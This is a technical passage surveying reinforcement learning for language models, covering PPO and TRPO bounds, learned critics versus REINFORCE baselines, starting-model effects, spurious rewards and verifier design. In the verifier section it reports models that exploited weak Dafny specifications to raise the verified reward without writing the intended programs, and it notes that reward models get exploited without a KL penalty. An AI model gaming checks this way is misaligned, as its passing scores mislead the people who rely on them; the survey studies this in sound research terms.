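A gradient gives a direction but doesn't say how far to move in it. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own data, so one bad step can spoil the next batch as well. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the result of a step:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

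Here $L$ estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's samples, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. If the advantages are exact, a step that maximizes the right-hand side cannot lower the true average reward.

The constant $C$ is so large that it makes steps too small for practical use. The algorithm, TRPO, therefore maximizes $L$ while keeping the *average* KL divergence below a fixed limit, which gives up the strict guarantee. $C$ also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards keep. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, which makes $C$ infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee.

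Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaced the limit with a simpler device. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several updates from each batch of samples, which plain policy gradients do not support: in their tests, repeated steps on the same samples often changed the policy destructively. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

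The *importance ratio* $\rho_t$ is the probability of the sampled token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

Suppose the clip limit $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when the model sampled it. If a few updates on the batch raise that probability to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3.

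- If the advantage is $+0.5$, the two terms are $1.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ and $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. The minimum is 0.60, which does not depend on the weights, so the gradient is zero. The token has already gained enough probability from this batch and stops pushing for more.
- If the advantage is $-0.5$, the terms are $-0.65$ and $-0.60$, and the minimum is the unclipped $-0.65$. The gradient is $-0.65$ times the score, so the next update lowers the token's probability. Earlier updates had raised the probability of a bad token, and PPO leaves itself free to correct that.

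When a token's ratio is below 0.8, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero if its advantage is negative, but not if its advantage is positive. Clipping never pulls a ratio back into the range, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can move it further out. On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO's gradient is the advantage times the score.

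Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged $-0.39$ because it ended up far worse than random on one task. The policies were small networks that started from random weights.

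### PPO in preference training

PPO came to language models largely through OpenAI. Researchers there developed it, and their colleagues used it in the papers that established training on human preferences: Ziegler and colleagues' original pipeline, Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, and InstructGPT in 2022, whose authors include Schulman. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) attributes PPO's status as the standard method to these early papers. In theory, PPO also suited the task, because it was meant to keep training stable and allow several updates from each batch of text, which was slow to generate.

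The reward in this setting combines the reward model's rating with a KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the generated text becomes less coherent as training exploits the reward model.

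The full method can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. A verifier removes the need for a reward model, but the critic still takes a lot of memory because it is also being trained. For a model of 7 billion weights, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the critic's share at 112 gigabytes including its optimizer, or 16 bytes per weight. The critic also needs its own learning rate and starting point, and its estimates must be kept current as the policy changes at every step.

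### The return to REINFORCE

Ahmadian and colleagues tested which parts of PPO are needed to train language models. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset. For each pairing of dataset and base model, all methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with reference texts from the datasets, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

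| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is REINFORCE with a baseline computed from the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt. Both RLOO and the version whose baseline comes from past rewards beat PPO in every column, and neither trains a critic.

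The team also tested which parts of PPO mattered. In Llama's dialogue training, the reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$, so relying more on the critic made the result worse. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off did no harm. Removing the importance ratio as well, which leaves an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline, did no harm either.

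Their explanation is that PPO solves a problem that arises with randomly initialized policies. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so its gradients are less noisy and its updates are rarely destructive. In the earlier example, a choice between two irrelevant words with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ adds noise with a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for even odds and about 0.01 when one word has probability 0.99. With 1,000 such choices, moving from even odds to 0.99 reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 6.3 to about 1.3. The number of rollouts needed to bring the noise down to the size of the true gradient falls from more than 1,500 to about 60.

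The experiment may understate how well PPO can do. On the Llama dialogues, the PPO model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. Replies that short will lose many comparisons, and a better-trained critic might have prevented the collapse in length. The judge was also a language model rather than a person. More important for RLVR, the answers were short and a reward model scored them, whereas a solution to a hard mathematical problem can run to thousands of tokens, of which only a few may decide the outcome.

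### Credit within long answers

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether finer credit assignment helps on mathematics by estimating the values without a critic. They restarted the current policy at each reasoning step, sampled nine continuations, and used the fraction that succeeded as the value of that step. TRPO had already included a "vine" version that branches in this way, but it required a simulator that could return to an earlier state. Restarting a language model from any point only requires feeding the partial answer back in.

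VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO (a PPO variant that replaces the critic with the average reward of a group) in tests on two sets of mathematical problems, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion weights. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the small model and two thirds on the large one.

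The same experiments are evidence against ordinary critics. The team measured the true value of each step by running 256 continuations from it, then tested whether the critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Yet it explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in rewards, a good score on a standard measure of critic quality. One likely reason is that a critic can explain much of that variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, without being able to compare steps within a solution. The results therefore support using better value estimates, but not necessarily training a second network to produce them.

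A learned critic did succeed in work from ByteDance. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging over 32 attempts. With ordinary PPO, the model scored 5. Its answers became drastically shorter, and it stopped reasoning before it answered. VAPO, which uses a learned critic, scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic.

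Two changes to the critic made the largest difference. Yue and colleagues had initialized it from a reward model, whose ratings of unfinished answers are misleading. They fixed this by training the critic for 50 steps before updating the policy. Without this step, the final score was 11. The second change was to $\lambda$. At the common setting of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so the final reward has almost no effect on most tokens in a long answer. VAPO therefore trains the critic on the final reward itself, with $\lambda = 1$. Without this change, the score was 33. For the policy, VAPO sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for an answer of $l$ tokens, so that each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 5% of the answer.

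The critic contributed less than VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO suggests. VAPO also uses an imitation loss on correct answers, which DAPO lacks, and scored 54 without it. Other experiments show little difference between training with and without a critic. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a reward of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO after 250 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model.

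Making a critic larger does not seem to make it more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. All sizes ended with similar errors, and results varied sharply between repeated runs. Shan and colleagues suggest that one pass through a network cannot do enough sequential computation, since judging a half-finished solution may require working out much of the rest. Their critic, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. On six mathematical benchmarks, it led to better policies in the long run than either an ordinary critic or methods without one. But before the main run can start, GenAC needs fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-5, followed by separate reinforcement learning.

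*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single pass but changes what the critic predicts. In one example, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The true chance of success fell by 0.99, while an ordinary critic's prediction rose by 0.04. The ordinary critic's predictions moved in the right direction about half the time at the start of the run and 46% of the time at the end. With $\lambda = 1$, such errors do not bias the average update, but they make the critic less useful for reducing noise.

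TPPO uses Bayes' rule, which makes the changes in value add up when expressed as log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \ln \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \ln \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 0.2, for example, the odds are 1 to 4. A token that is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds to 1 to 2, and the chance rises to 0.33. TPPO's critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them up. TPPO raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over ordinary PPO on models of 4 and 8 billion weights. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. It is unclear how such a small improvement in predicting direction could account for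 the whole gain.

### Recipes with and without a critic

Methods without a critic dominate the published work on RLVR. Shan and colleagues write that PPO-style methods "have fallen out of favor", although their own results support using a critic. The table covers research recipes and openly described models.

| Recipe | Year | Trained critic | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | No | Average reward of the group |
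| DAPO | 2025 | No | Average reward of the group |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | Yes | Critic, with the full final reward ($\lambda = 1$) |
| VAPO | 2025 | Yes | Critic, with $\lambda$ set by answer length |
| GenAC | 2026 | Yes | Critic that reasons in text |
| POISE | 2026 | No second language model | Linear probe on the policy's internal states |
| TPPO | 2026 | Yes | Critic that adds up changes in log-odds |

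POISE is a compromise that uses less compute than a separate critic. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear formula could predict success from internal states the policy already computes as it writes, often as accurately as a separate critic of the policy's size. The method samples two answers per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the internal states of the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer it judges. With equal compute, POISE outperformed DAPO on training tasks from six fields. However, its baseline is a single value for the whole prompt, so it divides credit within an answer as coarsely as REINFORCE does.

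A learned critic provides a baseline without needing several answers to the same prompt, so the same number of samples can cover more prompts. Choi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of answers and an equally good baseline, sampling one answer per prompt gives the least noisy gradient. Methods that average over a group of answers cover fewer prompts to obtain their baseline. In VAPO's experiments, however, sampling 16 answers to each of 512 prompts scored five points higher than sampling one answer to each of 8,192, even though its critic made groups unnecessary. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between good and bad answers to the same problem.

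## Choosing the starting model

Sampling 16 answers to one problem gives a useful contrast only if some of them are correct. How often that happens depends mostly on the starting model. The starting model is also the most obvious difference between current runs and those of ten years ago, when researchers applied nearly the same update to language and gained little.

### The odds of a first success

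Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the only correct answer is one particular sequence of ten. A model that picks every token uniformly at random succeeds with probability

$$50{,}000^{-10} \approx 10^{-47}$$

At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about $10^{30}$ years.

The table applies the pass@k formula to groups of 16 rollouts. The last column gives the expected number of successes from 512 equally hard prompts with 16 rollouts each.

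| Success rate per rollout | At least one success in 16 | Successes in 8,192 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 82 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 819 |

A low success rate would slow training even if sampling cost nothing. Suppose one weight $z$ sets the log-odds of success, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The exact gradient of the average reward is then $p(1-p)$, the same expression as for the correct answer in the three-answer example. A change in $z$ moves $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so under small gradient steps the success rate grows as

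$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Training that starts from a success rate of 0.001 takes about 76 times as long to reach 0.5 as training that starts from 0.1. Rare successes therefore require both more samples and more updates.

### Translation, summaries and captions

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time from a randomly initialized network. They illustrated the difficulty with *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each position. A random network has a perplexity of about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, while a good language model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. The typical probability of a ten-word reference sentence is therefore about 1 in $10^{40}$ under the random network and about 1 in $10^{17}$ under the trained model.

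Even the higher figure would be far too low if the reward required an exact match, but their rewards gave partial credit. They used BLEU for translation and captions and ROUGE for summaries, both of which measure how many short word sequences an output shares with a human reference. A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 gives no partial credit, so training with one requires a much better starting model.

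The MIXER method begins with ordinary imitation. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence while still imitating the rest, and extends the REINFORCE part in stages until it covers the whole sentence. Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE on summaries from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on captions.

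The reward may not fully explain the translation result. A method that used no reward, and only fed the model its own words during imitation, reached 20.12. But on summaries that method did worse than plain imitation, and the choice of reward clearly mattered. Training on BLEU gave a BLEU score of 9.32, while training on ROUGE gave a BLEU score of 5.80.

The gradual schedule later proved unnecessary. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, also started from models trained by imitation, but found little or no benefit in phasing in REINFORCE word by word. Their baseline was the reward of the caption the model produces when it always picks the most probable word. A sampled caption therefore gains probability only if it scores higher than the one the model would give in use. On CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human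 ones, one of their models went from 90.9 after imitation to 106.3, and their best system raised the record on a public benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7.

Gains were much smaller on strong translation models. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied REINFORCE to Transformers, the architecture that most language models now use. The table gives BLEU for three language pairs.

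| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then REINFORCE | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then REINFORCE mixed with imitation | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Adding training text improved translation more than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues added Chinese-only and English-only text to the imitation stage, using machine translation to supply the missing side of each pair, and the Chinese–English BLEU score rose from 24.29 to 26.13. Reinforcement learning then raised it by another 0.6.

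A learned baseline made no difference in their tests. They suggested this was because the trained model already concentrated its probability on a few outputs. Ahmadian and colleagues later gave the same explanation and attributed REINFORCE's earlier failures on language to random or weak starting models.

### Gains without an informative reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward caused such gains. REINFORCE raised their translation model's BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

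A constant reward behaves like a baseline, so its average update is zero, but individual updates are uneven. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1, then with a learning rate of 1, nine updates in ten raise the likely word's logit by 0.1, and one in ten lowers it by 0.9. Each context appears only a few times in translation training, so the rare large decrease often never happens and the likely word becomes even more likely. Choshen and colleagues called this the *peakiness effect*. They suspected that it improved BLEU by concentrating probability on words the model already ranked highly.

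They also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens. The starting probabilities came from a trained translation model, and one target token had the highest reward. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the target the most probable token only if it had started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. In real translation, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that REINFORCE helps only where the pretrained model is nearly right.

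Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the reward does matter when the model has something left to learn. Choshen and colleagues had used the same collection of texts for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a German–English model to a new domain, where its BLEU score was initially 20.35. Plain REINFORCE raised the score to 22.62, and subtracting the average reward as a baseline raised it to 24.53. A constant reward raised the score by at most 0.09. On text from the pretraining domain, informative rewards raised it by only about 0.5.

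In their reply, Kiegeland and Kreutzer answer the claim that the reward is irrelevant, but they agree with the original argument that all these methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn a reward. A useful starting model must succeed often enough to earn rewards but still have room to improve.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

Much stronger evidence that the starting model matters came in 2025, when researchers trained different base models with the same reinforcement learning method. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown puzzle. Given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, for instance, a player can answer $(30-25+3)\times 4$. They trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four rollouts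 per prompt. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the outputs:

- *verification*, or checking an intermediate result;
- *backtracking*, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- *subgoal setting*, or splitting the problem into steps;
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target.

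The Qwen base model showed all four habits more often than Llama did. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the team changed the habits directly to test whether they mattered. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, a step they called *priming*. When these habits included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

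Two controls help explain why. Priming Llama on wrong solutions that showed the right habits worked as well as priming it on correct ones, so it had not simply learned answers. Longer outputs alone did not help, since Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35% after priming on placeholder text of the same length.

A habit may matter this much because it makes rewards less sparse. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability 0.1. A model that can recognize a failed attempt and start again may fit five attempts into one rollout, and at least one of them succeeds 41% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has far more successes to learn from and can strengthen the habit that produced them. In the runs where Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

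Priming used puzzles of the same kind as the later training, with solutions from a stronger model, so Gandhi and colleagues ran a broader test. They sorted mathematical web pages into those that displayed the habits and those that mostly lacked them, and had a Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same question-thought-answer format. They then further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other and applied the same reinforcement learning. Llama performed about as well as Qwen when pretrained on the habit-rich set, but improved little when pretrained on the other.

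This is the most direct evidence here that the same reinforcement learning can work or fail depending on the pretraining text. It comes from only one puzzle and models with 3 billion weights, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to help on other tasks.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had presented reflection, in which a model reconsiders its own reasoning, as something that emerged during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. In its answers to 500 mathematical questions, the base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

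*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found signs of reflection throughout pretraining. The paper tested whether partly trained models could still solve a problem after being given a flawed chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, sometimes followed by "Wait,".

Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using the word after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

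Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with that word. The model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning removed the word completely while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. With a higher length limit, a control model that had learned to open sentences with "Next" reached similar accuracy.

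These results don't contradict the Countdown experiments, because a model can check its work without writing that it is doing so. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. Counting reflective words is therefore a poor way to choose a starting model.

### Testing a base model before training

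Success on the training problems is a more direct test, and Liu and colleagues recommend measuring it with pass@8. All six base models they tested, from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to DeepSeek-V3-Base with 685 billion weights, produced some correct answers. The Qwen2.5 models did best, even though DeepSeek-V3-Base is much larger. Their performance may partly explain why so many researchers used them to reproduce R1-Zero.

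The result depends heavily on the *template*, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the most probable token chosen at every step.

| Text around the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 0.0% |

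DeepSeek and Llama models answered questions more reliably with a template, as expected of models that had learned to continue text, but Qwen2.5 models answered most reliably without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the models resemble fine-tuned ones from the start.

A poor template can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. A developer who used DeepSeek-R1's template with Qwen2.5-Math-7B would start from a score of zero, and could gain up to 38 points just by teaching the model to cope with the template. The same problem affects the gain from Open-Reasoner-Zero's training recipe. Kou and colleagues found that the recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH-500 from 10.8% to 91.4%, but they note that the base model does badly with the recipe's template.

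### Random rewards and leaked test problems

If training mostly brings out what a base model can already do, an accurate reward might not always be necessary. In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested this with *spurious rewards*, which carry no correct information about the answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect. The effect did not appear in other model families.

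*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) took up the experiment with three such rewards:

- a *random* reward, which is 1 half the time whatever the answer;
- an *inverted* reward, which is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones;
- a *majority-incorrect* reward, which is 1 for answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives.

A random reward gives plain REINFORCE an average update of zero, just as the constant reward did in translation. The inverted reward's average gradient points directly away from higher accuracy. Any improvement under these rewards must therefore come from something other than information about which answers are correct.

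*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that training on random rewards with the clipping used in PPO and GRPO mainly changes the model's entropy. The usual upper limit on the importance ratio is 1.2, so a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit, because that would require a probability of 1.08. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already prefers, which helps only if its preferred method is a good one. This could explain why the same training helps one model family and not another.

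Contamination is another possible explanation. If the pretraining text included the test problems and their answers, training might improve results by making the model recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that this makes many reinforcement-learning results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes training with spurious rewards as switching the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers, and identifies the layers involved. However, it assumes part of what it sets out to explain, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

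The clipping study tried to rule out contamination by training on datasets absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is useful evidence, but the list may not cover all the pretraining text. The two explanations are also compatible, because a model that puts more probability on its most likely answer will also produce a memorized answer more reliably.

A gain on Qwen2.5 alone is weak evidence for a new training method. Researchers can also train with random rewards to see how much of the gain needs the verifier, and try a second model family to see how much depends on Qwen. Testing on new problems makes it less likely that the model is recalling answers it has already seen. Recall is less of a concern with Countdown than with published competition problems, because a program can generate new puzzles.

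### Mid-training

Developers now prepare models for reinforcement learning during pretraining. In a late stage called *mid-training*, they keep the next-token objective but change the text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes the mixture as the best web text plus *reasoning traces*, worked solutions that spell out each step. He says this stage is crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well and overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning.

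OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage, so researchers can see how much a model can change at this point. Kou and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Stage | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After main pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After reinforcement learning from that base | 84.9% | 12.68 |

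If all problems were equally hard, 16 rollouts would include at least one correct answer 1.6% of the time from the first checkpoint and 99.9% of the time after mid-training. Some of the increase may come from learning to present an answer properly rather than from learning mathematics, as the Qwen template results suggest. This distinction matters less at the start of reinforcement learning, because the verifier gives 0 whether the model presents its answer badly or gets the mathematics wrong.

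The checkpoints don't show which part of the new text was responsible, and Kou and colleagues call their evidence observational. Experiments that change the text and keep the reinforcement learning fixed can provide stronger evidence. Gandhi and colleagues did this on a very small scale with two sets of web pages. Liu and colleagues report that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level Llama-3.2-3B could reach through reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) for the finding that mid-training determines how well a model responds to reinforcement learning.

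The evidence supports the claim that better base models are the main reason REINFORCE-style training now works on language. On Countdown, changing the starting model roughly doubled final accuracy, whereas replacing PPO with GRPO made almost no difference in the experiment described earlier. But the gap between ordinary PPO and VAPO on Qwen2.5-32B shows that a capable base model does not guarantee success. OLMo-3 also gained about as much from reinforcement learning as it had from mid-training, so the starting model made the later gain possible but did not account for all of it.

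The spread of mid-training makes the claim harder to test on new models. In December 2026, Lambert wrote that it was unclear whether a "true base model", one with little ability to reason step by step in text, still existed either publicly or inside the labs. Kou and colleagues' counts support this doubt. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, and the base models of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B write it more than four times per 1,000. Reinforcement learning "from the base model" now often means starting from a model that has already been trained on worked reasoning.

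Older models such as Qwen2.5 are still available, but their results depend on the prompt template, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Early checkpoints of fully open models are another option. OLMo-3's checkpoint from before mid-training hardly ever writes "wait", but its accuracy on MATH-500 is only 0.1%, so almost none of its answers would earn a reward from a verifier.

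## Building the verifier and the set of problems

Once a model produces some correct answers, the verifier determines what the model learns from them. REINFORCE has no other information about the task, so training can improve only what the verifier can detect. For example, if a careful solution and a lucky guess on the same prompt both earn a reward of 1, they get the same advantage.

### From a finished answer to a reward

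For a mathematical problem, the verifier takes the final answer from its marked box, strips out spaces, units and currency signs, and compares the rest with the reference answer. If the two strings differ, a computer algebra program can test whether they are mathematically equal, for example by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. Without this step, the verifier would reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.

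A verifier produces a *false negative* when it rejects a correct answer and a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong one. An answer matcher ignores the reasoning, so it also accepts a right number that the model reached by a wrong route. This happens more often when the answer is easy to guess. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but only once in a thousand on an AIME problem, whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999. If the verifier accepted the right number anywhere in the text, a model could also pass by listing many numbers.

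To check a program, the verifier extracts the code and runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, because untested code may loop forever or delete files. It feeds in each test input, compares the output with the expected one, and usually gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass them all.

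A proof checker covers every input, but it checks only the properties in the written specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* found this problem in tasks written in Dafny, a programming language whose automatic checker proves that code meets its specification. Reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had exploited weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After a filter removed the vulnerable tasks, training that let the model revise its program over several turns raised the pass rate on the remaining benchmark from 9.7% to 31.1%.

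Writing a faithful specification can take a lot of expert work. The same thesis describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which used Lean to formalize a theorem from current research. A team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem.

Some instructions are easy to check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a fixed number of bullet points. These checks are exact but narrow, since a text of the right length can still be useless.

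When a model uses tools, its own tokens alternate with text the tools return, such as search results or error messages. The verifier typically checks only the end result, such as a final answer or the state of a code repository after the last edit. The update must leave the returned text out of the log-probability gradient, because the model did not sample it.

Reinforcement learning has raised the accuracy of search agents by up to 32 percentage points, measured by exact match with a reference answer. To find out where such gains come from, Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, had a trained model and its untrained version work on the same question together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. Across all 16 ways of dividing the roles, better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the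 gain. In larger models, and in those that already formatted their answers well, answer extraction accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to state an answer in the form that the matcher accepts.

### Tülu 3 and its forerunners

The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in November 2024. The team trained Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then added a final stage in which verifiers replaced the reward model. This stage used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, consisting of school mathematics problems, competition mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH (competition mathematics),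 and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval (checkable instructions).

These gains were small compared with those from the preceding preference training, which had raised the MATH score from 31.5% to 42.0%. Tülu 3 showed that one training stage for a general-purpose assistant could use several kinds of verifier, and DeepSeek-R1 later showed that training with verifiers could produce larger gains.

Reinforcement learning on program tests predates the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." In 2022, Le and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained a model called CodeRL with a reward of −1 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test, and +1 for one that passed them all.

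### What errors do to the average update

Suppose the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $f$, and that its errors are otherwise random. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward for the answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = f + (a - f)\, c(y)$$

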